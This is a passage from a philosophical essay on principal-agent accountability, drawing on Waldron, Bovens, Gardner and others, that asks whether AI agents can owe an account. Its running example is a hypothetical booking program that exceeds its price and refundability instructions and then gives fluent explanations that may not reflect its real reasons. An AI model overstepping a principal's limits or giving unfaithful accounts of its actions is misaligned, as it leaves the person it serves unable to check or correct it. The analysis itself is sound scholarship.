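# Accountability between principal and agent, and whether non-human agents can be held accountable

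## What "accountable" and "agent" mean

Accountability is a relation in which one party has to answer to another for something, by some standard. A minister answers to parliament for how a department spent its budget, and a builder answers to a client for a roof. Lawyers, political scientists and philosophers have studied the relation mostly with human beings in mind. But companies also act for people, and computer programs now do too. This raises the question of whether a non-human agent can be accountable, and what abilities it would need.

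The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), traces it to 1085, when William I required every property holder in England to render a count of what they held, and royal officials listed the results in the Domesday Books. Subjects then accounted to their king, but today the word mostly refers to the duty of those who govern to account to citizens. Bovens adds that French, German, Dutch and Japanese have no exact equivalent and do not separate "accountability" from "responsibility", which suggests that the line between the two is less firm than it looks in English.

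### Who, to whom, for what, by what standard

Most analyses of accountability share a core: A is accountable to B for X by standard S. Theodore Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, gives two everyday examples. A person is accountable to her neighbours for noise, by local ordinances and common decency. An employee is accountable to his employer for his work, by the terms of his contract. Only the employee's standard depends on his having agreed to it.

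Leaving out whom an agent is accountable to causes arguments. Lechterman cites the political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane, who found that the World Bank is very accountable to the governments that authorise it and very unaccountable to the people its decisions affect. Its defenders and critics can both be right, because they mean accountability to different groups. Leaving out the standard also causes problems. Staffan Lindberg (2009), in *Accountability*, considers a powerful patron who hands out favours in return for loyalty. His clients may regularly get protection or money from him, but if nobody has settled what he owes them and nobody can check what he does, Lindberg does not count him as accountable to them.

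Bovens calls B the forum. In his account, A informs the forum and justifies what it did, the forum can then ask questions and pass judgement, and A may face consequences. Writers disagree about whether the consequences belong in the definition. The forum is sometimes the principal, meaning the person or body for whom A acts, as parliament is for a minister. Often it is someone else, such as a court or a doctors' disciplinary tribunal. In *Accountability in artificial intelligence*, Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi (2023) likewise say that one party may delegate a task and another may have the right to ask how it went.

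### Four senses of "accountable"

Bovens complained in 2007 that the concept of accountability "resembles a dustbin filled with good intentions". Four uses of the word matter for non-human agents, and people often confuse them.

"Accountable" has several senses, and Jeremy Waldron's *Accountability* (2014) describes two of them. Agent-accountability is an agent's duty to report to a principal. For example, an estate agent buying a house for a client must tell her what he has been doing whenever she asks. Forensic accountability means that a tribunal can judge someone's actions against the law, as it can a kleptocrat's, whether or not he ever worked for anyone. The word is also used as praise, for instance of a city council that publishes its minutes and answers its letters. Finally, some philosophers, mainly Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, apply it to whatever is the source of a good or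 bad outcome, a use one can label source-accountability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* illustrates their view with a dog, which can wreck property or save a life without anyone thinking it morally responsible.

"Accountable" is easiest to claim when it is used as a compliment. *Two Concepts of Accountability* (Bovens, 2010) distinguishes accountability as a virtue from accountability as a mechanism. The virtue is a quality of an official or organisation, such as openness, fairness, responsiveness or a willingness to answer. The mechanism is an arrangement through which a forum can call somebody to account. Bovens finds that the first sense is especially common in American debate, and the second in British, Australian, Canadian and continental European debate. He cites a survey by Melvin Dubnick of bills before the US Congress between 2001 and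 2006, which found that between 50 and 70 bills in each two-year term had "accountability" in the title, including an Accountability for Accountants Act and a Syria Accountability Act. Most of these bills hardly used the word again, let alone defined it.

One World Trust, a charity, tried to measure accountability as a virtue. It assessed 30 large global organisations a year on transparency, participation, evaluation and the handling of complaints, and published a league table. Organisations can be ranked this way because some are more open than others, but the ranking doesn't measure whether anyone has the power to make them explain themselves. An agency might welcome questions even if no one is entitled to ask them, and a secretive agency might still be strictly audited.

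Bovens applies this distinction to an old debate about civil servants. In the 1930s and 1940s, Herman Finer wanted arrangements for correcting and punishing officials, up to dismissal, while Carl Friedrich relied more on officials' own sense of responsibility. They disagreed about government, but they were also partly talking about different things. Bovens thinks the two senses of accountability depend on each other, since a forum needs some idea of good conduct to judge by, and standards that nobody enforces have little effect. Lechterman points out that the double use is odd, because calling someone accountable is praise when it refers to a virtue, while someone who is forensically accountable is usually in trouble.

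### Neighbouring ideas

Richard Mulgan, in *'Accountability'*, defines the core sense as "being called to account for one's actions" and describes how writers extended the term to cover control, responsiveness and even dialogue between citizens, where no one is calling anyone to account. These extensions are understandable because each concept is closely related to accountability, but one can exist without the other.

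**Moral responsibility** is the condition of deserving praise or blame. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most theories require at least that a person had some causal control over the outcome, could have known what might follow, and was free to act otherwise. A minister may have to answer to parliament for a clerk's mistake she could not have foreseen, so she is accountable without deserving blame. Novelli and colleagues mention strict liability, where the law makes someone answer for harm regardless of fault. A person can also be blameworthy without being accountable, such as a man who secretly breaks a promise to a dying friend, because nobody is in a position to demand an explanation.

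Some moral philosophers would reject this division. Lechterman describes a view on which accountability is the part of responsibility that concerns when it is fair to blame or punish. His example is someone whose moral faculties have been blunted by long psychological trauma and who then commits a crime. They acted intentionally, so they are responsible, but full blame would be unfair, so they are not entirely accountable. On this view nothing can be accountable without being responsible, so if software cannot be responsible, it cannot be accountable either. Helen Nissenbaum, whom Lechterman contrasts with this view, holds that one can be accountable for what a subordinate, a pet or a technological artefact did. Her view links accountability less closely to blame, though in her examples it is still a person who answers.

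**Legal liability** is a debt to someone who has suffered harm, and a party can pay a debt without explaining anything. Kroll (2020), in *Accountability in Computer Systems*, illustrates this with the first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5 in June 1996. A software routine and its backup both crashed trying to fit a 64-bit number into 16 bits. The guidance system used the resulting bad data to correct a deviation that did not exist, and the rocket broke up and destroyed itself, with direct losses of about $370 million. The European Space Agency was plainly liable for the cost. Yet programmers, designers, requirements engineers, testers and project managers had all had a chance to catch the error, and none of them was directly answerable for it. Kroll grants that the agency could still blame the development organisation as a whole, and that this changed its engineering practice, so accountability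 was blurred more than absent.

Conversely, Parliament may question a minister about a failed policy and press her to resign, even if she broke no law and owes nobody money. Kroll also distinguishes accountability from duty. A judge has a duty to instruct the jury before it deliberates but does not answer to anyone in particular for doing so, although a higher court may intervene if the judge fails to.

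**Transparency** means that others can see what is going on. A government office that puts all its spending records online is transparent, but in Bovens's terms it is not yet accountable, because no particular forum has to examine them. Published records may also leave out what people need to check. In Kroll's example of a computerised lottery, anyone can understand the rules, and the code can be short and correct, but the operator could still run the draw a million times in private and announce the result he prefers. The winning number wouldn't reveal this. Conversely, a lawyer can give a client a full account of a private negotiation without the public learning anything.

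**Control** is power over what someone does. Several countries use an anti-alcohol lock, which stops a car from starting until the driver passes a breath test. The lock constrains the driver without requiring her to explain or justify anything. Bovens makes the same point about orders and financial incentives. By contrast, an ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints against public bodies, can question an agency and publish damning findings, but in many countries he cannot order it to change.

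Accountability is hard to separate from control. Bovens treats accountability as one form of control, and the political scientist Arthur Lupia defines an accountable agent as one over whom the principal can exercise control. By Lupia's definition, any program with a working off switch would be accountable. Lindberg, by contrast, holds that only an actor with some discretion can be accountable. An agent under perfect control, like a puppet, has no discretion, so its controller would have to answer for what it did.

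### Two meanings of "agent"

In law, an agent is someone who acts on a principal's behalf, such as an attorney, a broker, or an estate agent with power to sign for a client. In philosophy, an agent is whoever performs an action, as opposed to the "patient" whom the action affects. A burglar who works for nobody else is an agent only in the philosophical sense.

The phrase "AI agent" suggests both senses. It usually means a program that carries out a task without step-by-step human direction, which is an artificial agent in the philosophers' thin sense of a thing that acts. But these programs also do tasks on people's behalf, which brings the legal sense to mind and makes a bad argument sound good: AI agents are agents, agents are accountable to the people they act for, and therefore AI agents are accountable. The first premise is true if an agent is anything that acts. The second is true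 of attorneys and brokers because they have taken on a role that comes with duties. The argument doesn't show that the program has taken on any such role, or could.

The term "moral agent" can mislead in a similar way. On the standard definition, as Brey (2014) describes it, a moral agent can reason and act with reference to right and wrong, is expected by others to keep to moral standards, and is morally responsible for its actions and accountable for their consequences. Calling a program a moral agent in this sense assumes that it is accountable, so the label can't be evidence that it is. Floridi and Sanders avoid this circularity by changing the definition so that an artificial agent can be a moral agent without being responsible.

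Other writers do not count the machine as A. Kroll argues that software is generally the subject of the records, and that the party who answers must be a moral agent, which he says can include corporations. Novelli and colleagues describe accountability in AI as an expectation placed on designers, developers and the organisations that deploy the systems. Two people can therefore agree that "AI must be accountable" when one means the program and the other means the company.

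### The wrong train ticket

Suppose a traveller asks for a refundable train ticket costing less than £100, and her agent buys a non-refundable one for £140. She has spent at least £40 more than she allowed, and if her plans change she loses the full £140.

If the agent is a human assistant, the parts of the relation are easy to identify. He is accountable to the principal for the purchase, and the standard is the instructions she gave. She can ask him what happened. He may have clicked on the wrong fare, or he may have bought a non-refundable ticket because the refundable ones had sold out and he judged that she had to be at the meeting. She may accept his reason, or reject it and stop giving him errands.

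Suppose instead that the agent is a travel company. A clerk made the booking, on a system somebody else had configured, under a contract with the firm. The company might refund the £140 within the hour and never say what went wrong. It might also send a courteous letter from a manager who had no part in the booking. If the customer wants more than that, it is unclear whether she should expect it from the company as a body, the person at the top, or the clerk for his own share of the mistake.

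Finally, suppose A is a software agent. The traveller typed her request and gave the program her card details, and it searched, chose and paid. The log records each step. If she types "why did you buy this one?", the program returns a fluent explanation. It is unclear whether that explanation is an account of the purchase or only reads like one, and what the program stands to lose if she finds it unsatisfactory. Other candidates for A are the firm that runs the service and the developer of the underlying model. Some would add the traveller herself, because she picked the tool and gave it her card. Does the program owe her an explanation, or does someone else owe her one about the program?

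## What an agent owes its principal

To decide whether a program owes the traveller an explanation of her £140 ticket, we need to know why any agent owes a principal one. Lawyers have answered that question for legal agents such as estate agents, brokers, attorneys and accountants. Waldron uses their answer to explain what politicians owe citizens, but it can be described without politics.

### The basic arrangement

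A principal wants something done that she cannot or will not do herself, perhaps because she lacks the skill or the time. She empowers an agent to do it, and may leave him to find out what would be best. The agent acts in her name and must tell her what he has done, either at intervals or when the work is finished. She can then change his task or end the arrangement.

An estate agent owes his client an account of what he does because the business is hers. He spends her money and may be able to sign a contract that binds her. Waldron notes that each has authority over the other, since the agent can commit the principal to a deal and the principal controls the agent. If someone else can sign a lease for her, she has an obvious claim to know what is in it. The traveller has the same claim on her human assistant, since he spent her money.

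Someone can have duties concerning people without being accountable to them. Waldron imagines a king who regards his realm as family property. The king's sheriffs are his agents and must account to him, even for how they treat the people, because looking after the people is one of the king's obligations. The people cannot demand an account. They may denounce a king who neglects them, or rebel, but nobody thinks that he works for them. Charles I still expressed something like this view on the scaffold when he declared that "a subject and a soveraign are clean different things". Officials owe the people an account only when government business counts as the people's own.

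### How this differs from answering to a court

Agent-accountability differs from forensic accountability, the kind that a tribunal enforces, in whom one answers to and in who sets the standard.

An agent is accountable to a particular person, who may ask questions that a stranger may not. In Waldron's view, a defendant is accountable to the law and not really to any person. A prosecutor brings him before a tribunal, but neither the prosecutor nor the tribunal has the standing of a client.

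A court also has to apply a standard that already exists, while a principal chooses her own. She may dismiss an estate agent because she disliked how he haggled, even if he found exactly the house she described. Ferejohn (2007), in *Accountability in a Global Context*, draws a similar contrast between legal and political accountability, and adds that a political principal need not give any reasons for punishing or rewarding an agent. Voters do not have to justify their votes, and a prime minister may be entitled to sack a minister without giving a reason. In legal accountability, the agent knows the rules beforehand, and a third party with no personal interest in the case should apply them. The Athenians used both kinds of accountability. They audited officials leaving office, but citizens could also expel a politician by ostracism, where nobody could give reasons.

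An agent can therefore follow every rule and still fail his principal, or please her while breaking the law, as when a broker makes his client rich by insider trading. The two kinds of accountability sometimes overlap, for instance when an agent's report reveals a theft and the client takes him to court. But Waldron objects to treating one as a substitute for the other. Supporters of judicial review sometimes call it a form of democratic accountability, even though judges apply a given standard rather than choosing their own as voters do. Likewise, a booking service might comply with every consumer regulation and still have to answer to a traveller who thinks it chose badly.

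### When the account is due, and in what form

Waldron thinks that even honest and competent agents owe their principals an account. A client who trusts her accountant completely may still ask, without insulting him, what he put on her tax return. People often think of accountability as protection against rogues, and Waldron agrees that accounts can expose abuse. He links this view to what the political theorist Judith Shklar called the liberalism of fear, which justifies checks on rulers by the harm they could do.

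Once the principal asks, the agent must supply the information and may not tell her to find out for herself. As far as possible, he must also explain it in a way she can understand. Waldron's examples are an estate agent explaining a difficult lease, an accountant explaining complicated tax changes, and a lawyer explaining a plea bargain he has negotiated. In each case the client hired a professional partly because she knows less than he does, so her ignorance can hardly excuse him from explaining. By this test, the traveller's assistant could not just send her a list of every fare he had looked at if she could not tell from it why he bought the £140 one.

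Waldron treats informing the principal as part of accountability itself, not just as something she needs before she can hold the agent accountable. He therefore holds officials responsible for voters' ignorance of what their governments do, which critics of democracy often treat as the voters' problem, and he calls officials' refusal to inform the public "simple insolence". Edward Rubin, reviewing the argument in 2015 for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, applies it to *United States v. Richardson* (1974). Rubin says the Supreme Court let the CIA keep its budget secret, even though the Constitution requires a published account of public spending. Waldron allows that secrecy may be necessary in very specific areas, so his principle alone would not settle how much of a spy agency's budget to publish.

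An agent owes an account even if nobody told him what to do. In 1774 Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol that a member of parliament should not take instructions from constituents. Waldron thinks Burke was still accountable to them, and that some scholars miss this because they confuse being accountable with taking instructions. In 1777 Burke sent his constituents a long account of his votes and speeches on the American crisis, and he accepted their verdict when they voted him out in 1780. An agent with discretion has more to explain, because the principal cannot infer what he did from what she asked for. If the traveller had set no price limit, she could still ask her assistant why he spent £140. If she could judge him only by her instructions, the relation would start to resemble forensic accountability, with her instructions serving as the law.

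### More than one principal

Waldron gives the example of a couple who hire an estate agent but disagree about what they want from him and how well he is doing. He says the agent can manage for a while by deferring sometimes to one and sometimes to the other. But eventually the couple must decide whether to bid on a house, how much they will pay at most, and whether to fire the agent if one of them wants to. They need a way to make these decisions, and it isn't the agent's place to provide one.

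Larger groups of principals use elections to settle disagreements about their agent. The voters in a constituency, for example, decide by majority vote whether to keep their MP. Waldron thinks she is accountable to all her constituents, and that it is misleading to say the vote makes her accountable to the majority, because the vote is how the constituents resolve their disagreement about what to do with her.

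Thomas Hobbes thought that a ruler could not be accountable to the people. He argued that individuals with conflicting interests become one people only by having a sovereign who acts for them, so apart from the sovereign there is no united principal to demand an account. Waldron replies that once people share a political system, they can develop ways of communicating and acting together that no longer depend on the ruler who first united them. He also argues that officials owe an account to individual citizens, not only to the people as a whole. A single citizen cannot remove a government, but she can ask what it is doing with public money, and officials are not entitled to tell her that it is none of her business.

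Principals and agents also form chains. A civil servant answers to a minister, who answers to parliament, whose members answer to voters. The people in the middle are agents of those they answer to, and act as principals towards those who answer to them. Waldron adds that they have a duty, as well as a right, to demand accounts from those below them, because they do so on the voters' behalf. A minister who never questions her officials is therefore failing as an agent herself.

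### Agents and trustees

A person can act for someone's benefit without being their agent, as a trustee does. The settlor sets up a trust, the trustee runs it, and the beneficiary gains from it. Suppose a grandmother leaves money in trust to pay for her grandson's education. He cannot spend it on a motorbike instead, or replace the trustee because they don't get on. As Waldron describes the law, a beneficiary who wants an account must seek it through a court, under fairly rigid conditions and on the settlor's terms. This makes a trustee's accountability much closer to the forensic kind.

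John Locke described government as a trust, and argued that the people could overthrow a legislature that betrayed it. Waldron thinks Locke could say this only by using the legal idea loosely, because the beneficiaries of a legal trust have no such power. The Venetian republic was closer to a legal trust. Everyone there accepted that government business was public business, and the senate scrutinised officials, but ordinary Venetians could not demand an account from anyone.

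Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, use "trustee" more broadly, for anyone who holds an office with discretion and answers afterwards for how well they carried out its duties. Judges are their clearest example, since a judge who bent the law to please the government that appointed her would betray her office. They contrast trustees with agents, whom they take to be instruments of the principal's will. Waldron's agents have more freedom than that, so an MP who uses her own judgement can be a trustee in Grant and Keohane's sense and an agent in Waldron's. A judge is harder to fit into his model, because the people who appoint her are not entitled to judge her rulings by whatever standard they like.

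### Answering to someone who is not the principal

Bovens calls whoever demands an account the forum, and whoever answers to it the actor. The forum can be a superior, a journalist, an audit office, a parliament or a court, and many forums never hired the actor they question. The actor can be a person or an organisation.

He divides answering to a forum into three stages. Suppose a patient dies during routine surgery and a medical tribunal investigates. The surgeon first informs the tribunal by handing over records and explaining what she did. The members then question her, perhaps asking why she carried on after the patient's blood pressure fell, or why a page is missing from the notes. Finally, they judge her, and may clear her, criticise her or take away her licence.

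The surgeon was not the tribunal's agent, and a defendant is not the agent of the court that tries him. This is a serious objection to anyone who thinks accountability is always owed to a principal. It is a weaker objection to Waldron, who treats agent-accountability as only one meaning of "accountability". He can class courts and professional tribunals as forensic, because they apply existing rules, and he can say that a parliamentary committee questions ministers on the voters' behalf.

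Other cases fit neither of his categories well. Grant and Keohane describe how activists in the late 1990s criticised Nike for using contractors who ran sweatshops. Nike had not necessarily broken any law, and it did not work for the activists. But they judged it by standards that had spread informally, and they could damage its reputation. Bovens's definition covers this case because it includes actors who only feel obliged to answer a forum. But the definition is too broad to separate justified demands for an account from unjustified ones. We can use Waldron's narrower idea to do that, since it justifies the principal's demand by the fact that the agent is handling her affairs.

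Collecting people's opinions is much weaker than either relation. Waldron uses the term consumer-accountability for cases where an organisation thinks it a good idea to take account of what certain people want. His example is a public medical service that responds to calls for accountability by pointing to the review cards its patients fill in. The service decides what to do with the cards, so the patients gain no power over it.

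### The World Bank and the people it affects

Sometimes an organisation's principal and the people most affected by its decisions want very different things from it. Grant and Keohane examine this problem at the World Bank. They distinguish a delegation model of accountability, in which the people who entrusted an organisation with power are entitled to judge it, from a participation model, in which the people affected by its decisions have that right.

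Governments created the World Bank and fund it, and its weighted voting gives the major financial powers control of its executive board. As an example of these governments' influence, Grant and Keohane cite the former chief economist Joseph Stiglitz, who had to resign after severely antagonising the US government. On the delegation model, this is how accountability should work. A farmer who loses her land to a dam that the Bank helped to finance, however, gave the Bank no authority and cannot remove its officials. On the participation model, she is still one of the people they should answer to. In 2000 the Bank itself spoke of "empowerment" for poor people, to make public institutions more accountable to them. Grant and Keohane point out that the same reasoning could extend to the Bank.

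The farmer is in a similar position to the king's subjects. A finance minister could demand to know how the Bank treated the farmer, just as the king could question his sheriff, but this would not give the farmer herself a right to ask.

If everyone had to answer to the people they affect, almost everybody would have a claim. Grant and Keohane note that anyone who buys petrol could then claim a place in the deliberations of OPEC, the oil exporters' group, and anyone affected by world interest rates could claim a say at the US Federal Reserve. Delegation identifies the principal more clearly, but many powerful bodies, including multinational firms and charities that campaign abroad, did not get their power by delegation from any public. If only delegated power required an account, these bodies would not have to account to the outside world.

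Lall, a political scientist at Oxford, finds that since the 1990s the Bank has adopted strict versions of almost every type of mechanism for accountability to parties beyond its member states, while many smaller institutions have kept the older model. An article in Progress in Political Economy about the book *The Good Hegemon* describes the development banks' formal procedures for people seeking recourse for environmental and social damage. The book argues that the United States pushed for these procedures and that the banks tried to resist them. If so, outsiders gained a hearing largely because a powerful principal insisted on it. The procedures also address harm after the banks have caused it and do little to prevent it.

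### Whether accountability requires sanctions

Writers who agree on who should answer to whom still disagree about whether accountability requires the power to sanction. Fearon (1999), in *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, argues that it does. He considers A accountable to B if people understand A to be obliged to act on B's behalf, and B can sanction or reward A for how she does it. Chief executives are accountable to their boards in this sense, and boards to their shareholders. Waldron quotes Fearon's complaint that talk of accountability without sanctions blurs the distinction between accountability and moral responsibility.

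Bovens, citing Richard Mulgan, also includes the possibility of sanctions in his definition, though the forum need not actually punish anyone. Without that possibility, he thinks, being held to account would be no different from volunteering information. He writes "consequences" because "sanctions" sounds too formal. In many countries an ombudsman cannot impose formal penalties but can still be very effective in getting people redress, and having to explain oneself in front of television cameras may be a penalty in itself.

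This view explains why a ruler who holds weekly press conferences does not seem accountable if nobody can remove, sue or embarrass him. He may answer every question, but he can stop whenever he likes. The view also explains how accountability can affect conduct in advance, which economists try to capture in their models of incentives. But punishment alone is not enough. Grant and Keohane, who also include sanctions in their definition, deny that one state holds another accountable just by attacking it. Both sides must generally recognise the standard and one side's right to judge the other by it.

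Waldron says that an agent owes an account even when there is no question of sanctions, so an agent may not refuse to report on the ground that nobody is considering firing him. He says Mark Philp agrees. In *Delimiting Democratic Accountability*, Philp (2009) warns more broadly that theorists distort the concept of accountability when they inflate it to serve their own models and principles.

Suppose an accountant has closed his practice and is moving somewhere his last client could never pursue him. She asks how he handled her tax return. He still seems to owe her an answer, though she can do nothing to him if he refuses. Fearon would have to say either that he is no longer accountable to her or that he still faces some penalty. A different accountant tells his client, "Fire me if you like, but I won't say what I did with your money." She plainly still has a claim to an account after firing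 him, and Waldron can explain why. If an account mattered only for deciding on a penalty, she would no longer need one.

The two sides are closer than they first appear. Waldron's definition lets the principal sanction the agent, replace him or end the relation, and Bovens requires only that consequences be possible. They differ mainly over cases like the emigrating accountant, where nothing can happen to the agent. To some extent they are answering different questions, since Waldron is interested in what the accountant owes and Bovens in whether anyone can hold him to it.

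Lindberg takes a middle position. He thinks accountability requires a right to punish an agent for refusing to give information or justify his conduct, but doesn't require a right to punish the conduct itself. An ombudsman, for example, typically cannot penalise an agency for a bad decision but can take it to court for withholding information. Lindberg's view keeps Bovens's distinction between an account and a courtesy, while treating the account as important in its own right. It still excludes the accountant, because nobody can punish him even for refusing to give an account.

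Ending the relation is not always a sanction, either. A client may let her estate agent go because she has decided not to move, without thinking he did anything wrong. So the fact that a principal can replace her agent does not show that she can penalise it, which matters when the agent is a machine.

### What the agent must be able to do

For something to fill the agent's place in this relation, the following must hold:

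- It acts for someone. A principal has given it a task and the authority to carry it out, and it is handling her affairs.
- It has some discretion. If it only passed on her choices, like Lindberg's puppet, she would have to answer for them herself.
- It can owe her something. A parking machine prints a receipt, but if the paper runs out, the machine has not broken a duty to the driver.
- It can tell her truthfully what it did and why, in terms that she can understand, and can answer her further questions.
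- It can recognise who is entitled to an account. An accountant should not discuss a client's tax return with a stranger, and an agent with two principals has to notice when their wishes conflict.
- She can change its task or end the arrangement, and it accepts her decision.
- It stands to gain or lose from her judgement, if Fearon, Mulgan and Bovens are right about sanctions. Waldron and Philp would not require this.

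## Why an accountable agent must be able to give an account

According to Lechterman, accountability requires that the parties broadly agree on the terms of their relation and that whoever owes the account can give it on those terms. He uses these conditions to explain the "accountability gap" that many writers see in AI. Sometimes people disagree about whether anyone owes them an account, and sometimes they agree that someone does but never receive a satisfactory one.

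The traveller could settle the terms by choosing a booking service whose contract promises to explain every purchase. That promise would be of little use if neither the firm's staff nor its software could explain why the program bought a £140 ticket. Lechterman gives the more serious example of American judges who were using a biased algorithmic tool in sentencing, as a civil society organisation revealed in 2016. The judges did not understand the tool's criteria, partly because the method was proprietary, so even a judge who wanted to explain a defendant's rating to him could not have done so.

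### Records, explanations and justifications

Suppose a client asks a tree surgeon to prune her pear tree, and he cuts it down instead. His worksheet shows that he felled the tree at eleven o'clock, which is a record of what happened. He might add that his saw slipped and cut through the trunk, which explains why it happened. Or he might justify felling the tree by telling her that it had a disease that would have killed the rest of her orchard. This justification gives his own reason for felling it, which she can accept or dispute.

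A record of how a system works does not always explain its decisions. Lechterman mentions that when Reddit released the code for its content moderation algorithm, prominent computer scientists could not agree on how to interpret it. He recommends careful documentation, standard operating procedures and checks that software matches its specification. These can justify more confidence in a system's results, but they do not make its decisions fully explainable.

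An explanation also differs from a justification. The philosopher Angela Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, points out that "Why are you so short?" can only be a request for an explanation, because it makes no sense to ask someone to justify her height. The legal philosopher John Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, imagines that A hits B, and B then knocks C over. If B simply fell onto C, we can explain the collision without citing B's reasons, just as we could if A had toppled a fridge onto C. If the blow enraged B and he hit C, mistaking him for A, B had a reason, although a poor one, and C can ask him for it. Gardner says that B explains himself away in the first case and explains himself only in the second.

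### The argument from inability

Some people conclude that machines cannot be accountable because they cannot justify what they do. Their argument can be set out like this:

1. To be accountable is to owe an account.
2. An agent can owe only what it is able to give.
3. Giving an account means offering reasons that one recognises as one's own.
4. So an agent that cannot offer reasons it recognises as its own is not accountable.

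The conclusion follows from the three premises and applies to parking machines, dogs and babies as well as software, but each premise can be challenged.

### Does being accountable mean owing an account?

Waldron's agent-accountability requires the agent to be able to give an account, because it is the duty to report to a principal. Novelli and colleagues also treat an account as essential. They add that the agent must be open to questions from others, because someone who answers only to himself is not accountable.

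Antony Duff's *The Reciprocity of Criminal Responsibility* (2024) divides accountability into answerability and liability. A court calls on a defendant to answer a charge, and if the prosecution proves it and he has no answer that clears him, he is liable to conviction and punishment. Answerability and liability usually go together, but a magistrate can order a dangerous dog destroyed without expecting it to answer a charge. Someone who thinks liability is enough for accountability will reject the first premise.

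David Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, also uses "accountability" for something close to liability. He thinks there are three kinds of moral responsibility:

- Attributability means that an attitude or action reflects on someone's character. A mother may go on loving her son, a serial killer, even though she judges him worthless. Shoemaker thinks her love tells us something about who she is, but that it would be pointless to ask her to justify it.
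- Answerability means that others can assess the reasons she takes to justify what she did.
- Accountability means that others may sanction her, if only by expressing resentment, for violating the basic demands of a relationship.

Shoemaker illustrates the difference between answerability and accountability with a married couple. George gives Martha carnations every anniversary, missing her hints that she would like something else, and she is quietly disappointed. In another version, he has several affairs, and she swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker thinks George is answerable for the carnations and accountable for the affairs.

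Smith replies that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility there is. She thinks George is answerable in both cases, and that Martha reacts more strongly to the affairs because they are worse. If Martha finally snapped at him about the carnations, her reaction would have changed without any change in George. Smith also suspects that the mother does have reasons for her love, which come from the life she has shared with her son.

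This dispute affects how much the argument from inability can prove. On Smith's view, a program could be morally responsible for buying the ticket only if the purchase reflected its own judgement of what mattered, for instance that arriving on time was worth an extra £40. Without such judgements, it could not be morally responsible in any other sense. Shoemaker distinguishes three kinds of responsibility, and a program might have one without the others. According to a review of his 2015 book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, attributability concerns the quality of someone's character, answerability the quality of her judgement, and accountability the quality of her regard for other people.

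Shoemaker's evidence comes from people rather than machines. In his book's abstract, he points to our mixed feelings about people with conditions such as dementia, clinical depression or psychopathy, who seem responsible in some ways but not in others. Talbert, in *Judgmental Alternatives, Empathy, and Moral Responsibility*, doubts that Shoemaker has good grounds for requiring different abilities for each kind of responsibility, and so doubts that he can distinguish the kinds. Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, draws on theories like Shoemaker's to argue that people could hold AI systems responsible, but admits that this would fall short of the robust responsibility we ascribe to natural moral agents.

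### Can an agent owe an account it cannot give?

Suppose a bookkeeper leaves his client's books on a train. She asks where £3,000 went, and he doesn't know. He still seems to owe her an account, just as a bankrupt still owes his creditors money. If he owed her only what he can still give, such as his recollections and the story of the lost books, a dishonest bookkeeper could escape his duty by burning the books. Keeping the books was part of his job, so he must also answer for losing them.

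The second premise is therefore false as stated. Philosophers often defend such premises with the slogan "ought implies can", meaning that nobody can have a duty to do what they are unable to do. Gardner calls this a large falsehood inflated from several small truths. One of these truths is that norms cannot regulate the actions of anyone unable to follow norms. This suggests a better premise, that an agent can owe an account only if it is the kind of agent that can treat a duty as a reason to act. Unlike a parking machine, the bookkeeper can do this even without his books.

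The ability to give an account need not be sophisticated. Gardner thinks a child has it once she can point to a rule as her reason for doing something, even if she cannot yet explain why she follows the rule. An AI agent can write "I did this because you told me not to spend more than £100." It is harder to establish whether the instruction was the agent's reason for acting or just altered its output, and whether there is a difference.

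On Gardner's view, legislation could not make an agent able to give an account. A statute could require officials to treat a baby as responsible, but the baby still could not explain itself, and its responsibility would be a legal fiction. Likewise, a parliament could enact that booking programs owe their customers an account. Firms and courts would have to act accordingly, but the law would not make the programs able to give one.

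The agent must also still be able to give an account when someone asks for one. In *The Mark of Responsibility*, Gardner argues that responsibility spans the time between an act and the demand for an explanation. Criminal law reflects this by treating insanity at the time of the crime separately from unfitness to plead at trial. A second bookkeeper might have kept perfect books but now have severe dementia. His client can learn from the books where all her money went, but it would be odd to insist that he still owes her an explanation. So the duty can remain after a bookkeeper loses his papers, but it probably ends when he can no longer understand what his client is asking.

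Software may raise this problem quite often. If the firm replaces the model behind its booking service in February, a traveller who complains in March about a January ticket will be questioning a program that did not buy it. The new model can read the old log, but it would not be giving its own reasons for the purchase, just as a new bookkeeper reading his predecessor's ledger would not be giving his own reasons for the entries.

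### Reasons of one's own

Gardner's own theory gives the third premise its best support. He defines basic responsibility as the ability to explain oneself by offering justifications and excuses. Someone who offers a justification claims to have had good enough reasons for the action. Someone who offers an excuse concedes that they did not, but claims good reasons for the belief or emotion that led to it. In his example, someone wanders onto a film set, takes the action for a real fight and injures an actor in what he thinks is self-defence. He is wrong to injure the actor, but his fear is reasonable. The justification or excuse only has to be intelligible as a reason, even if it does not succeed.

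Gardner thinks people value the ability to account for their actions not only because it can get them out of trouble. In the early 1990s, English courts heard several cases of women who had killed men who abused them. Some could have pleaded diminished responsibility fairly easily on the psychiatric evidence, which would have reduced murder to manslaughter. Campaigners wanted them to be able to plead provocation, which would have had the same effect but was harder to argue. Gardner explains that a woman who pleaded provocation claimed to have had good reason for her anger, whereas a plea of diminished responsibility attributed the killing to her disturbed emotional condition.

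But principals do not always want reasons. A bank customer who asks for an account of her spending wants a statement, and that record is a complete account because the bank made the payments on her instructions. She needs reasons when an agent has made choices on her behalf, as when her accountant decides how to present her income to the tax office. So the third premise is too strong as a definition of giving an account, but it is plausible for agents with discretion. How much they must explain depends on the terms, as Lechterman's first condition implies.

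It is also unclear what makes a reason the agent's own. At a minimum, the reason must actually have guided what the agent did, and the agent must be able to cite it and respond when someone challenges it. A stricter reading would also require the agent to endorse the reason and care whether it was a good one.

Smith is closer to the minimal reading. She doesn't think a person must have consciously considered her reasons, or even remember them. Someone with sincere egalitarian views may still take a job applicant's race as a reason not to trust him, and others can demand that she justify this even though she would deny it. Gardner goes further and requires a true statement of one's reasons. In *Relations of Responsibility* (2011), he adds that anyone who can explain herself cannot help wanting to. A program that explained its purchases only when asked, and had no interest in whether anyone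 understood them, would lack that desire.

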